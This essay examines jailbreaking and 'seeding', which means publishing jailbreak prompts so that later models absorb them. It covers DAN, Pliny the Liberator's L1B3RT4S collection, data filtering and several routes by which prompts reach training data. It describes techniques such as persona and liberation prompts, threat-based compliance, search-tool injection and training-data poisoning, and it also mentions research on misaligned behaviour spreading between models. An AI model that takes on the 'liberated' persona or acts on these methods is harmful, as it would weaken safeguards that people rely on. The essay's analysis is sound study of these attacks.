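# Publishing jailbreak text in the hope that future AI models absorb it

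## Jailbreaks, safety training and the people who publish prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a chatbot to answer requests its safety training taught it to refuse. People began writing and trading jailbreaks within weeks of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late November 2022. Many of them post their work where anyone can read it, including the companies that gather web text to train the next model. At least one prominent jailbreaker, who goes by Pliny the Liberator, has spoken approvingly of later models absorbing his prompts. Seeding means publishing text in the hope that models trained later will learn from it. Whether it could work depends on how a chatbot learns to refuse requests.

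### How a chatbot learns to refuse

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar products run on large language models, which developers train in stages. The first stage, pretraining, uses by far the most text. The developer gathers a huge amount of writing, mostly from the web, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that did come next gets a slightly higher probability. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, facts and many voices, and can continue a sermon, a repair manual or a villain's monologue. But it does not consistently act as an assistant. Given a question, it may answer or may write more questions, because the web contains many lists of questions.

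Post-training, the later stages of training, turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers first train the model on sample conversations. People then compare two of its replies to the same prompt, and the model's weights are adjusted to favor the kind of reply they prefer. This second method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Safety training is the part of post-training that deals with harmful requests, where the preferred reply is a refusal or a redirection toward something harmless. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) reported that in ChatGPT's first months, the things to avoid included controversial opinions, stereotypes and help with crimes. It also cited a Time magazine investigation, which found that OpenAI had paid contractors in Kenya to label toxic text so that ChatGPT could learn to detect and avoid it. Successful safety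 training gives the model a safety disposition, a settled tendency to refuse or redirect harmful requests.

Safety training adjusts the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. It changes which answers the model is likely to give but removes little of the knowledge behind the answers it stops giving. Kevin Liu, a start-up founder who got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions in February 2023, told The Washington Post that many safeguards felt "a little tacked-on to a system that fundamentally retains its hazardous capabilities." Companies also run separate software that blocks prompts or replies in forbidden categories, and a change in the model would not switch it off.

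### What a jailbreak does

Suppose a publisher of detective novels has trained its chatbot never to give away an ending. A reader asks who the murderer is, and the chatbot declines to say. The reader then asks it to play a retired librarian discussing the book with an old friend, in a village where everybody has already finished it. The chatbot plays the part and names the murderer.

This probably happened because the publisher's safety training contained many direct questions about endings and few scenes with village librarians. In such a scene, the learned refusal was weak, and pretraining had taught the model how to continue fluently. The reader's description of the librarian is a mild case of persona text, which describes an unrestricted character for the model to play. If the reader had instead written that the publisher kept the chatbot locked in a cellar and that it was now free to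 speak, that would be a liberation prompt, a jailbreak worded as freeing the model from restraint. Real prompts often combine persona text with a claim of liberation.

Either way, the model's weights don't change. A reader who opens a new conversation and asks about the colonel gets the refusal again. An ordinary jailbreak is therefore temporary, and each user has to supply it. Seeding, if it worked, would change the model itself.

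Jailbreaks still exist but have become harder to find. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December talk from the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that every frontier model remained vulnerable, although the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. A jailbreak for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. In May 2026, The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* described Italian researchers who got past the safety controls of 31 AI systems by writing their requests in verse.

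### Prompts in public, from DAN onward

The best-known early jailbreak is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". This simple persona text describes an AI character that no longer follows its rules, and the user tells ChatGPT to play the part. The Washington Post credited it to a college student, Walker, who posted it on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum in December 2022. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* dates the first guide to 15 December and names a different Reddit account, so the authorship is not quite settled.

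Within days, some users found that the prompt no longer worked. They suspected that OpenAI had closed the loophole, but the company declined to comment. Users reworded the prompt until it worked again and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. DAN 5.0, which went viral in February 2023, added a game in which the character lost points for becoming cautious again and would cease to exist at zero. Users cannot delete ChatGPT, but they reported that the threat worked. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told The Washington Post that the model only predicts the most probable next word. In the human writing ChatGPT learned from, a plausible response to a death threat is to act afraid and comply.

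The people behind DAN gave modest reasons for it. Walker told Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, that he had spent about an hour and a half testing his prompt and meant the character to be neutral, unlike the "evil" versions of ChatGPT that others were making. He thought the restrictions were also blocking some material that should have been allowed. The user behind DAN 5.0 wanted to see whether the trick would work and how popular the post would get. David Blunk, who wrote DAN 3.0, agreed that OpenAI should act responsibly but found the model "too restrictive", and he expected unrestricted open-source models soon. Nobody in Getahun's account mentions teaching anything to ChatGPT's successors.

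Early in 2023 Alex Albert, a 22-year-old student, set up Jailbreak Chat, a website that collected jailbreak prompts. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) described the site that April. Albert gathered prompts from Reddit and other forums and added his own, and visitors submitted more and voted them up or down based on how well they worked. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models, though it might warn, suspend or ban users who kept breaking its rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reposted one of Albert's jailbreak posts with a comment supporting "democratized red teaming". Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

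*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides the best early count of jailbreaks. It draws on 15,140 prompts collected from Reddit, the chat platform Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. It identifies 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, from 803 user accounts. Most of these accounts (632) shared a jailbreak only once, while 28 curated jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. Most jailbreaks appeared on Reddit and Discord until August 2023, but from September prompt-sharing websites supplied about three quarters of them. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, or roughly a page of text. One of the five most effective had stayed online for over 240 days.

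Those figures are old and leave out jailbreaks that people kept private. The Spokesman-Review noted that some jailbreakers share their methods widely while others hoard them. A private jailbreak may well keep working longer, since a company has less chance to notice it, but only a published one can end up in the text that a company gathers from the web.

### Pliny the Liberator, L1B3RT4S, BASI and BT6

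By 2024, people routinely announced new jailbreaks when a model launched. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024. VentureBeat (2024) reported that an anonymous X user posted a prompt for "liberating" it at 2:29 that afternoon. He called himself Pliny the Prompter (@elder_plinius), after the Roman naturalist Pliny the Elder, and now usually appears as Pliny the Liberator. His prompt combined precise instructions with what looked like arbitrary symbols. A decorative line in the middle spelled out his name, so any copy of the prompt, including one in a training set, would contain it.

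Pliny told VentureBeat that he had started about nine months earlier and had never jailbroken anything before. That would be around August 2023, which conflicts with VentureBeat's date of May 2023 for the founding of his Discord server. He did contract work at the time, some of it red teaming. VentureBeat wrote that OpenAI had patched the GPT-4o prompt. Pliny thought none of his jailbreaks had ever been fully patched, and that a few retries or a couple of changed words would usually get one working again, but VentureBeat did not test this.

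His main collection is L1B3RT4S ("libertas", Latin for freedom, with digits replacing some letters), a public repository of jailbreak prompts on the code-hosting site GitHub. The prompts target the leading models of several companies. SourcePulse's *L1B3RT4S by elder-plinius*, a summary on a site that catalogues GitHub projects, repeats the repository's tagline, "Totally harmless liberation prompts for good lil AI's!", and its promise to liberate all flagship models. In January 2026, a sidebar in SourcePulse's *Jailbreaks-GPT-Gemini-deepseek- by ShadowHackrs*, an entry on another jailbreak collection, showed about 17,000 stars for L1B3RT4S and gave its age only as one year. A star is a GitHub user's bookmark, so the count measures attention and is weak evidence of how many people use the prompts. The two entries also show that text about the repository appears on sites Pliny does not run.

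Pliny says the Discord server, BASI, began with him and a handful of friends from Twitter setting one another challenges. *Jailbreaking AGI*, a December 2025 episode of the Latent Space podcast with Pliny and a collaborator called John V, put its membership at 40,000 and spelled its name "Bossy". If the figure is right, it is about three times the 13,500 user accounts that Shen and colleagues gave for Reddit's dedicated jailbreak forum in 2023. If the earlier pattern holds, far more members read than write.

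BT6 is a much smaller group led by Pliny. Latent Space counted 28 "operators", whom the group admits after checking their skill and integrity, and reported that BT6 is not interested in jobs whose data it cannot release as open source. BT6's web page, *Frontier AI Red Team*, calls the group an elite hacker collective and Pliny "infamous for breaking every frontier model within hours of release". This is advertising, though the GPT-4o case, at about four hours, fits the claim.

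### The model as a captive

The word "jailbreak" was used for phones before it was used for chatbots. Owners of early iPhones jailbroke them to install software that Apple did not allow, which gave the owners some freedom. Much of the writing about chatbots instead describes the machine as the one being freed. Walker's original prompt describes DAN as having "broken free", and he told The Washington Post that the point was "just to say, like, 'Be your real self.'" Pliny the Prompter introduced himself on GitHub in 2024 as a "latent space liberator", latent space being the model's internal numerical representation of text. He told VentureBeat that he was "liberating the AI" and removing its "chains", partly to lower the chance of a future conflict between humans and sentient AI. The notes to the Latent Space episode use harsher language, including refusing to "lobotomize" models and "RLHF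 lobotomization", though the wording may be the hosts' and not Pliny's. Another interview with Pliny led Downes (2025) to ask, in *elder-plinius*, whether guardrails censor the AI as well as the people who use it.

Taken literally, the picture is that a true self exists first and safety training then confines or removes it. The order of training gives this some support, since pretraining comes first and much of what the model learned then remains after it is trained to refuse. But a pretrained model can continue text in thousands of voices, and none of them is obviously the real one. When DAN professed a deep wish to become a real person, the prompt had just described an AI escaping its confines, and such a wish is a likely next line in that story. AI systems might still have interests that training harms, but a jailbroken chatbot's talk of freedom is poor evidence of them.

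Many jailbreakers don't use the imagery of liberation. Albert told Metz that a successful prompt felt like unlocking the next level of a video game. But a prompt written as a liberation contains both a technique and a small story about an AI that throws off its makers' rules. A model trained on enough copies could in principle learn either one.

### From a wish to a changed model

For seeding to succeed, four things have to happen in order.

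A company's web crawler collects a jailbreak prompt posted for fun in the same way as one posted in the hope of reaching a later model. But the practice can be called deliberate only if someone posts prompts with that hope.

For the text to enter a model's training data, the developer must collect the page, or a copy of it, before the training cutoff (the date after which no more text was added) and must not filter it out. A chatbot that can search the web may also repeat text from a page it was never trained on. In 2023 Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, hid a line in white text on his web page that listed Roko's Basilisk, the evil AI of a well-known thought experiment, among his notable friends. A day or two later, Metz reported, Bing's chatbot named Roko as one of his friends. That was far too soon for a new round of training, so the chatbot almost certainly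 found the page by searching the web while answering.

Next, the model has to learn something from the text, which is a tiny share of its training data. One possible sign of learning is that the model recognizes a name, handle or phrase. There are reports of this, including one about a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But a name like DAN also appears in newspaper stories, research papers and encyclopedia entries, and a model can learn it from those without having been trained on the prompt.

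Last, safety behaviour has to change in the direction the publisher hoped for. The sign of this is compliance, meaning that the model gives an answer it should have refused. Recognition is not enough, since a model may describe DAN accurately and still decline to play the part. Recognition may even make refusals more reliable, because developers can use public jailbreaks as examples of what to refuse. Sean McGregor, founder of the Responsible AI Collaborative, made a similar point about ChatGPT's users when he told Getahun in February 2023 that "we're helping them build their guardrails through the examples of our queries."

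## Publishing prompts in the hope that models will absorb them

It is much harder to tell why someone published a jailbreak than to see that it is public. Similarly, a retired cook who puts her soup recipes on a website may be writing for her grandchildren and never think about chatbots. If she knows how companies train them, she may foresee that next year's models will learn from her page and not care. She may like the idea of a stranger getting her advice from a machine. Or she may have built the site so that models would learn from it, in which case she will probably put her name in every recipe.

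Jailbreakers who publish prompts can have the same four attitudes: giving no thought to training, foreseeing that models will absorb the prompts, welcoming this, or publishing in order to bring it about. Seeding requires hoping for absorption, so a person who merely foresees it is not seeding. A person who welcomes absorption is seeding only if they already hoped for it when they posted. Someone who had no such hope, but is delighted to find out later that a model knows their prompts, was not seeding.

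The clearest seeders are people who publish a prompt in order to change later models. To identify them, it helps to ask whether they would have posted the prompt even if they were sure no model would ever train on it, and whether they wrote anything into it that makes sense only if a model will.

### Statements before 2025

Judging by their published remarks, the people behind DAN and Jailbreak Chat belong with those who gave no thought to training.

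In Pliny's first long interview, in 2024, VentureBeat asked him what his goal was and what effect he hoped to have on AI companies and users. He said he intensely disliked being told he couldn't do something, and that each new jailbreak felt like a personal victory over the researchers on the other side. He hoped to make people realize that guardrails were "relatively fruitless endeavors". He said his Discord server existed to teach prompt engineering and to cultivate a wise group of "AI incantors" who would help bring about a benevolent superintelligence. He therefore hoped to shape future AI through people. He did not mention models learning from his text, although the questions gave him the chance to and his GPT-4o prompt already contained his name.

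*Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) describes a July 2024 conversation on X in which Dominick Romano, who hosted weekly sessions for people experimenting with language models, suggested that someone could deliberately insert malicious prompts into public datasets to affect later models. He expected the effect to appear about six months later, because companies retrain their models periodically. Romano was explaining how an attack might work, and nothing in the account suggests that he wanted to carry one out.

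People who post jailbreak prompts online can now easily foresee that models might absorb them. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, states in its account of data poisoning research that anyone can create online content that might end up in a model's training data. John V told Latent Space that several AI security start-ups "actively scrape" (automatically copy) the BASI server to build their guardrails, which he found hilarious. Members who know this and keep posting can foresee that some system will learn from their prompts. But the systems in his example are defensive products, and knowing about the scraping doesn't mean that members post in order to influence them.

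### The "seeded" post of early 2025

In early 2025, after Alibaba released its Qwen 2.5-Max model, Pliny claimed on X that he had jailbroken it with an 11-word prompt. According to the technology news site The Stack, he said the prompt drew on "custom protocols I seeded into the internet months ago" through L1B3RT4S, and he offered obscene rap lyrics as proof.

Elsewhere in the post, Pliny wrote that the prompt used the model's search tool to inject his protocols. This method requires no training, and Mark Riedl's hidden joke apparently reached Bing's chatbot the same way. On its own, the phrase sounds like a plan to get into training data, and some observers described the attack as poisoned training data. The Stack noted that Pliny had not used that term.

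He also wrote the post in triumph, months after he had put the prompts online. He may have published them with this use in mind, or he may equally have published them for human readers and discovered later that a search tool could fetch them. The word "seeded" fits the first explanation better, but people often choose such a word after they know the outcome. The post is good evidence that by early 2025 he liked the idea of his public text reaching models by some route, but it is weak evidence of what he intended in 2024.

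Within days, discussion had turned to training. *Poison in the Pipeline*, dated 6 February 2025, describes a DeepSeek model that had apparently learned from Pliny's repository, and calls this data poisoning. Pliny is listed as a co-author, which suggests that he accepted the description, but it is unclear how much he wrote. The text refers to him in the third person, and "I" clearly refers to Marco Figueroa, who worked on 0DIN, a bug-bounty program for generative AI. 0DIN also sells a tool for scanning AI systems, which the page advertises, so the publisher had a commercial reason to present the danger as real. The post mentions "adversarially planted seeds" but never states that Pliny built the repository to plant them.

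### The December 2025 interview

Pliny came closest to stating an aim in his Latent Space interview. Discussing L1B3RT4S about nine minutes in, he explained the dividers, the decorative lines of symbols that run through many of his prompts. He first said that their unusual tokens disrupt the flow of text and reset the model. He then added, "I like to throw in some latent space seeds", and gave his signature as an example. He said that "the more they train against this repo", the deeper the "latent space ghost" gets into the models' weights. He brought up data poisoning himself and said it had been fun to see his divider turn up in unrelated WhatsApp messages.

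The wording comes from a rough automatic transcript, which calls him "Kleiny" and "Tony" in different places and writes "waits" for "weights" where he describes the ghost embedded in the models. The hosts' show notes support the gist. They list "weight-space seeds" among the topics and describe the divider as embedded deep in model weights, so the hosts understood him to be talking about training. The notes don't establish his exact words, though, and two of his phrases could mean quite different things.

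One is "latent space seeds". Pliny describes jailbreaking as a way of exploring a model's latent space, and a seed could be a phrase that starts the exploration in a certain direction within a single conversation. The summary published with the transcript gives this interpretation. On this reading, the seeds have no effect after the conversation ends, and only his next remark, about the repository, concerns training.

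The other is "train against". Elsewhere in the interview, Pliny uses the phrase for teaching a model to refuse a known jailbreak, when he recalls that Anthropic had "trained pretty heavily against" one of his older templates. If he meant the same thing here, he was enjoying the irony that a company studying his prompts to block them also teaches its model his name. The model would learn the signature together with a refusal, whereas prompts that a crawler collected from the repository for pretraining would come with no refusal attached. The model would learn his name either way, but he would have little reason to expect compliance from a model trained to refuse him.

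At the end of the interview, Pliny was invited to give the audience a closing message and recited a few Latin words and a jailbreaking slogan. One of the hosts asked whether he was messing with the model that would transcribe the episode, and John V joined in with a similar phrase. Everyone present understood that podcasts are turned into text and that models read text. The transcript is now on the web and includes the slogan.

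### Boast, joke or plan

There are good reasons not to take these statements at face value. Pliny's reputation brings him work, and having a signature in the weights of leading models makes a good story. His claims have also grown. In 2024 he said nothing about training, in early 2025 he claimed to have used a search tool, and by the end of that year he claimed that his signature was in the weights. Boasting would explain this growth, but it mostly casts doubt on how much he has achieved. He could still sincerely want the effect he exaggerates.

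The idea that he was joking fits the end of the interview well, but it fits the rest less well. He made the remark about training while seriously explaining how his prompts work, and the hosts treated it as a factual statement.

The explanation that Pliny claimed credit after the fact fits the dates best. The blogger remyhax, an outsider, gives a version of it, writing that Pliny has been jailbreaking models for so long that newer ones are aware of his work. In that account, a prolific writer with an unusual name left a lot of text online without planning to influence models, they learned about him, and he then began to describe the result as something he does. The signature fits this account too, because it has an obvious use that doesn't involve training. People copy prompts, and a name inside the text keeps the credit with its writer.

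But after-the-fact credit can explain only what Pliny published before he heard the claim that models train on his repository. He has known of that claim since early 2025 at the latest, and he has spoken of it with pleasure. What he has added since then meets the definition of seeding in its milder form, because he welcomes absorption and publishes knowing that it may happen. There is much less evidence for the stronger claim that he publishes in order to change later models. He has never said that he would stop if no model trained on his text, and when he explains why he publishes, he talks almost entirely about people.

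The evidence of intent also comes from only one person. Romano described the method without expressing a hope that models would absorb the prompts, and John V was laughing about start-ups that copy a chat server. A few remarks by the jailbreaking community's most famous member are too little evidence to describe seeding as something the community is trying to do.

### Pliny's case for publishing

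Alongside the jokes, Pliny has a serious defense of open publication, which begins with freedom of information. He told Latent Space that human minds and AI models are heading for a symbiosis, in which the freedom of one will be reflected in the other. If people increasingly think with the help of a chatbot, a company that decides what the chatbot won't discuss also decides, to some degree, what its customers can think through. A public jailbreak lets users make that decision themselves by copying and pasting a prompt.

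He also argues that secrecy leads to bad testing. No company employs enough researchers to explore the practically unlimited number of things a person can type into a model. Outsiders will find flaws that the staff miss, but they can build on one another's work only if they can see it. VentureBeat quoted him calling public red teaming a "public service" that does part of the companies' job for them.

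By his own account, Pliny has turned down money because a company would not release its jailbreak data. When Anthropic invited the public to break a new set of safeguards, he got about halfway through the eight levels before a fault in the interface let him reach the end by resubmitting an old answer. Anthropic fixed the fault, reported that nobody had yet won and invited people to keep trying. Pliny refused to start again unless the company released the attempts it was collecting. It offered a bounty of $20,000 or $30,000 (he wasn't sure which) but not the data, so he stayed out. He did lend his name to a track in a prompt-hacking competition whose organizers agreed to publish the dataset.

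Failure First, a site that publishes tests of AI safeguards, extracted 149 prompts aimed at 40 platforms from his collection and ran them. It did not need to ask him, because his license lets anyone reuse the material.

These arguments support showing prompts to people. They support welcoming absorption only when combined with Pliny's further view that safety work does not belong in a model's weights. He thinks that a seasoned attacker who meets a refusal will quickly switch to another model, so refusals mainly affect ordinary users, and that training a model to refuse makes it less capable and less creative. He would put safety work into the physical world and security work into the software around the model. For example, if an AI agent knows somebody's grandmother's credit card number, he would fix the hole through which the number could leak before he considered retraining the agent. Someone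 who shares these views has little reason to worry about a model absorbing a jailbreak, because they believe the refusals it might weaken don't protect anyone.

### The replies

Anthropic, an unlikely source, has provided some support for the claim about switching models. On 12 June 2026 it disabled its new model Claude Fable 5 after a US government directive. Anthropic later wrote that the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around the model's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then tested several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 and one from OpenAI, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities, so an attacker who wanted only to find those could have used another model.

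Safeguards still seem to make misuse harder. 0DIN (2026) ran a catalog of known attacks against successive Claude models and counted 130 working jailbreaks for Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because the suspension cut the testing short, and a model that resists old attacks can still fall to a new one. Even so, the decline is hard to reconcile with the idea that guardrails are fruitless. The UK AI Security Institute also found that some jailbreaks now take hours instead of minutes. The added difficulty matters a good deal if most would-be misusers are neither skilled nor patient. Pliny's position is also awkward, because if prompts alone defeated every model, he would have no practical need for later models to absorb them.

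Wide testing does not have to be public, either. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had the US government, the UK institute and several private organizations attack its safeguards for thousands of hours. The company chose these testers, and they were far fewer than the whole internet, but the example shows that a developer can bring in outsiders without publishing the results.

Anyone can copy and use a published prompt, and its writer can't control who does. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* describes a Russian-speaking criminal who posted a jailbreak tutorial on a forum in March 2026. Another user confirmed that the methods worked. By late June, the criminal was selling an automated hacking tool with the jailbreaks built in. Any other reader of his tutorial could have built and sold a similar tool. Some researchers avoid this problem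 by publishing only a description of what a jailbreak achieved and sending the prompt itself to the affected companies.

An ordinary jailbreak affects the person who chooses to use it. If absorbed text weakened a model's safety disposition, it would affect everyone who used the model, including a school that had picked it because it refuses certain requests. This conflicts with the argument from freedom, because Pliny objects to companies making such choices for their users, and anyone who weakened a model this way would also be making such a choice for users, without telling them.

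He also could not easily undo it, because deleting a repository does not delete the copies on other sites. Kevin Breen, of the security firm Immersive Labs, told The Stack that developers can clean up the data they hold but cannot fix the entire internet. Whatever a model has already learned is stored in its weights, and no one can simply find it there and delete it.

"Cannot be recalled" is probably too strong. Nolan (2025), writing in Fortune about research on data poisoning, quoted one expert's "preliminary evidence" that further training on carefully chosen, clean data helps such influences decay. A developer who knows there is something to remove therefore has a partial remedy, at some expense, but the person who posted the text can't use it. If a company has released a model's weights for anyone to download, cleaning its own copy also doesn't change the copies other people have.

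### Holding a technique back

Fable 5 also showed how serious the consequences of a public jailbreak can now be. Shortly after the model's release on 9 June 2026, Pliny claimed to have "liberated" it, SecurityWeek reported. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026), he also published what he said were its hidden instructions, and Anthropic replied that his examples did not prove a real jailbreak of the core safeguards. The model became unavailable three days after its release. 0DIN named Pliny's viral post as the proximate cause. Anthropic instead cited the Amazon report, and its account deserves more weight because it was dealing directly with the government. On either account, a bypass contributed to the model's removal, which reduced the freedom Pliny wants users to have.

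In July 2026 he withheld a technique from the public so that those who could fix the flaw would be told first, a security practice called disclosure. This was partly consistent with his earlier statements. In 2024 he had defended red teaming "when done responsibly", as a way to find and patch harmful vulnerabilities before they got out of hand. In the Latent Space interview he said that jailbreak data should be open but that its release "can be on delay".

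Pliny's decision to withhold the technique is some evidence that filling future training sets with jailbreaks is not his main purpose. If it were, he would want his best technique published before the next training cutoff. The evidence is limited, because he has already published a large collection of jailbreaks and may still publish this one. Developers can also train a model on a disclosed technique, though to teach it to refuse.

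## How a public prompt can reach a later model

The idea of planting text for future models is almost as old as ChatGPT. In the blog post *I'm worried about adversarial training data*, probably from 2023, Theia Vogel wrote that hackers can get text into a company's training data by posting it on the public internet, without breaking into the company's headquarters, because sites such as Reddit and GitHub feature heavily in most training datasets. Vogel then gave GPT-2, a small older model, extra training on about 50,000 questions and answers, including 100 copies of one exchange that recommended an imaginary hacking app. Afterwards the model recommended the app in reply to reworded questions, and even to someone looking for a flight to New York.

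Vogel could put the text directly into the training set with the desired answer attached, but someone who posts a jailbreak online doesn't control whether a developer collects it or what text comes after it. How a model learns to respond to a prompt depends heavily on what followed the prompt in training, which differs among the five routes a public prompt can take.

### Crawled pages and code repositories

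The most direct route is through pretraining. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes in detail how the company gathered its pretraining text. It started with 245 billion raw web pages from outside suppliers and Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and assembled a separate collection of source code. Code and English web pages each made up about 35 percent of the 23.8 trillion pretraining tokens. A GitHub repository like L1B3RT4S could enter such a dataset through either collection, because GitHub stores its files alongside code and displays them on ordinary web pages.

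In pretraining, the model learns to predict the prompt and then whatever comes next on the page. For example, a page might contain only the prompt about the retired librarian, written for the chatbot that refuses to give away the endings of detective novels. A model trained on that page learns to write such prompts and to expect another prompt or the end of the file afterwards. If a reader has also pasted in the chatbot's reply, the model learns that the murderer's name comes next, which is much closer to learning compliance. Collections of prompts tend to omit the reply, while people boasting on a forum have a reason to include it.

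A signature used in many prompts also appears in the training data more often than any single prompt, so a model could learn Pliny's divider well and remember little of the text around it.

### Descriptions, quotations and other models' writing

Newspaper stories, research papers and social media posts usually explain what a jailbreak prompt achieved and quote a line or two of it. A model trained on them would learn facts, such as what DAN stands for or that Pliny attacks new models on the day they appear. It could also learn mistakes, such as the name "Kleiny", which appears in place of Pliny's in the automatic transcript of his podcast interview. It would not get a working prompt from these sources unless the writer reproduced one in full.

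These stories could also affect a model by describing how AI systems behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found more misaligned behaviour in models trained on ordinary writing about AI than in models trained without it. The study used a blocklist to remove discussion of AI in general, so the result doesn't show how much accounts of jailbreaks contributed.

A third route is through text written by other models. A model that has learned a phrase may repeat it in an answer, someone may post the answer, and a crawler may collect it for the next model. Vogel worried that one popular poisoned model could spread its bad examples to many later datasets, because people already used AI output to build training sets. If Pliny's divider really appeared in unrelated WhatsApp messages, it could spread this way.

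What the later model learns depends on the model that wrote the text. Usually it would learn ordinary prose, perhaps with a stray signature. But a disposition can apparently also pass from one model to another through text that looks harmless. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes experiments that trained models on records of an AI agent's work, some of which contained harmful actions. Models trained on the records with those actions removed were misaligned just as often as models trained on the full records. A jailbreak could spread this way only if the first model had already acquired the disposition, since a model that merely knew Pliny's divider could pass on only the divider.

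### Collections made for safety training

Developers also gather jailbreaks on purpose. They may write a refusal to go with each one, or let the model respond and reward it for refusing. Both methods use the published text to train the model to refuse, which is the opposite of what the text's author wanted.

Reflection AI used both methods. It first trained Beam on examples of reasoning through safety questions, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that included jailbreaks. In the company's own tests, the finished model refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complied with 81.5 percent of harmless ones. Its failure to comply with the rest of the harmless requests gives some support to Pliny's complaint that refusal training makes models less useful, although the figures don't show how much of that failure came from the jailbreak tasks.

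Public jailbreaks are convenient material for this work. Shen and colleagues found more than a thousand on websites and chat servers, and the competition track named after Pliny produced an open dataset. John V also told Latent Space about start-ups scraping the BASI server to build guardrails, though he named none of them. But a guardrail is often a separate classifier, a small model that sorts prompts into acceptable and suspicious ones. Training it on BASI's messages teaches it to flag similar text but does not change the chatbot's weights.

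*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025), a study of such classifiers, lists "chatgpt", "openai", "ethical" and "dan" among the most common keywords in its jailbreak prompts. A classifier trained on prompts like these could treat the name DAN as a warning sign, even in an innocent question about the history of jailbreaking. The start-ups' scraping may also capture text that pretraining misses, since an ordinary web crawler doesn't join Discord servers.

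Safety training is probably the most important of the five routes. Developers choose the jailbreaks deliberately, so the prompts don't have to pass a filter designed for billions of pages. Safety training also comes late, after any training on web pages about the same prompts. Developers are most likely to include the best-known jailbreaks, so the more widely a jailbreaker spreads a prompt, the more likely the next model is to be trained on it paired with a refusal.

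A model trained to refuse a jailbreak prompt may still comply with variations of it. Pliny says he got through the first levels of Anthropic's public challenge with a modified version of the template that the company had trained against. The model may have learned to refuse the template's wording but not the underlying technique, though his account alone doesn't prove this.

### Pages fetched during a conversation

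A chatbot with a search tool can load a jailbreak from a web page into its current conversation. Pliny described his attack on Qwen in early 2025 this way. Like an ordinary jailbreak, the page may change the chatbot's answer, but it doesn't train the model. Deleting the page stops chatbots from finding the jailbreak, unless someone has copied it.

Removing material from the training data doesn't protect a model from text it reads while in use. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on data from which they had removed biology text related to possible weapons. They then wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The models had never learned the material, but they did well when given the relevant abstract with the question. Similarly, a developer could remove every jailbreak from the training data and still have a chatbot that follows one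 it finds online.

The effect can last if someone publishes the chatbot's answer and a crawler collects it, but then the text has entered training through one of the other routes.

### What keeps a prompt out of pretraining

Most of the text that a crawler collects never reaches a model. Reflection AI cut its 245 billion pages to 97 billion by removing exact copies. From the general English text that remained, it removed 53 percent of the tokens as near-duplicates, then 68 percent of the rest with simple rules, and then 55 percent of what was left with a trained classifier. About one token in fifteen survived all three steps. The odds for a jailbreak could be higher or lower, because the filters don't remove text at random.

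Training data filters select mainly for quality. Reflection AI also filtered out harmful content, but *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes the usual practice as simple rules that catch little of it, such as blocking particular web addresses or explicit profanity. A jailbreak in polite English could pass such rules. Prompts full of symbols and digits might be filtered out more often, since Reflection AI sets a minimum proportion of letters for its code files. A newspaper article about the same prompt, written in clean prose, would probably pass. If so, ordinary filtering lets through more text about jailbreaks than actual jailbreaks, which makes a later model more likely to recognise the prompts than to know how they work.

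Deduplication removes copies, so it defeats the most obvious way of seeding, which is to post the same prompt thousands of times. An exact method compares a short fingerprint of each document, so changing a single character gets past it. Developers therefore add a fuzzy method that also finds near-copies. Deduplication removed more than half of the remaining web text in Beam's case, though Vogel dismissed it as a "dumb" script that an attacker would have to sneak past. It is less effective against text that really varies, such as the many rewritten versions of DAN or ten different articles that quote the same sentence.

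Deduplication can even favour a well-known jailbreaker. When identical code files appear in several repositories, Reflection AI keeps the copy from the one with more stars and forks (a fork is another user's copy of the whole repository). L1B3RT4S has thousands of stars, so its copy would usually be kept over an obscure imitator's, and the file would stay in the repository that bears Pliny's name. The company removes code files with restrictive licences before this step, so L1B3RT4S would benefit only if its licence passed that check. The remaining data may be used more than once in training. On average, Beam trained on its English web text 1.5 times and on its code 2.3 times.

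Authors can also ask developers to leave their text out. A website's robots.txt file lists the pages that crawlers should avoid. The makers of some test sets put a canary string, a long unique code, in every document so that developers can search for the code and discard the document. Both methods rely on the developer's cooperation, and neither works for a copy posted without the marker. They are useful to a researcher who wants to publish jailbreaks without teaching them to the next model, but someone who wants a model to absorb the text will leave the marker out.

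### The months before release

A prompt that passes every filter can still take months or years to reach a released model. Reflection AI pretrained Beam in just under four weeks and spent another four on its main run of reinforcement learning. Together these stages took about two months, not counting data collection, an intermediate stage of training and safety tests. Delays used to be much longer. Vogel noted that LLaMA, released in 2023, had used web crawls only up to 2020. In a 2024 conversation with Pliny, Dominick Romano guessed a delay of about six months, which falls between these two cases.

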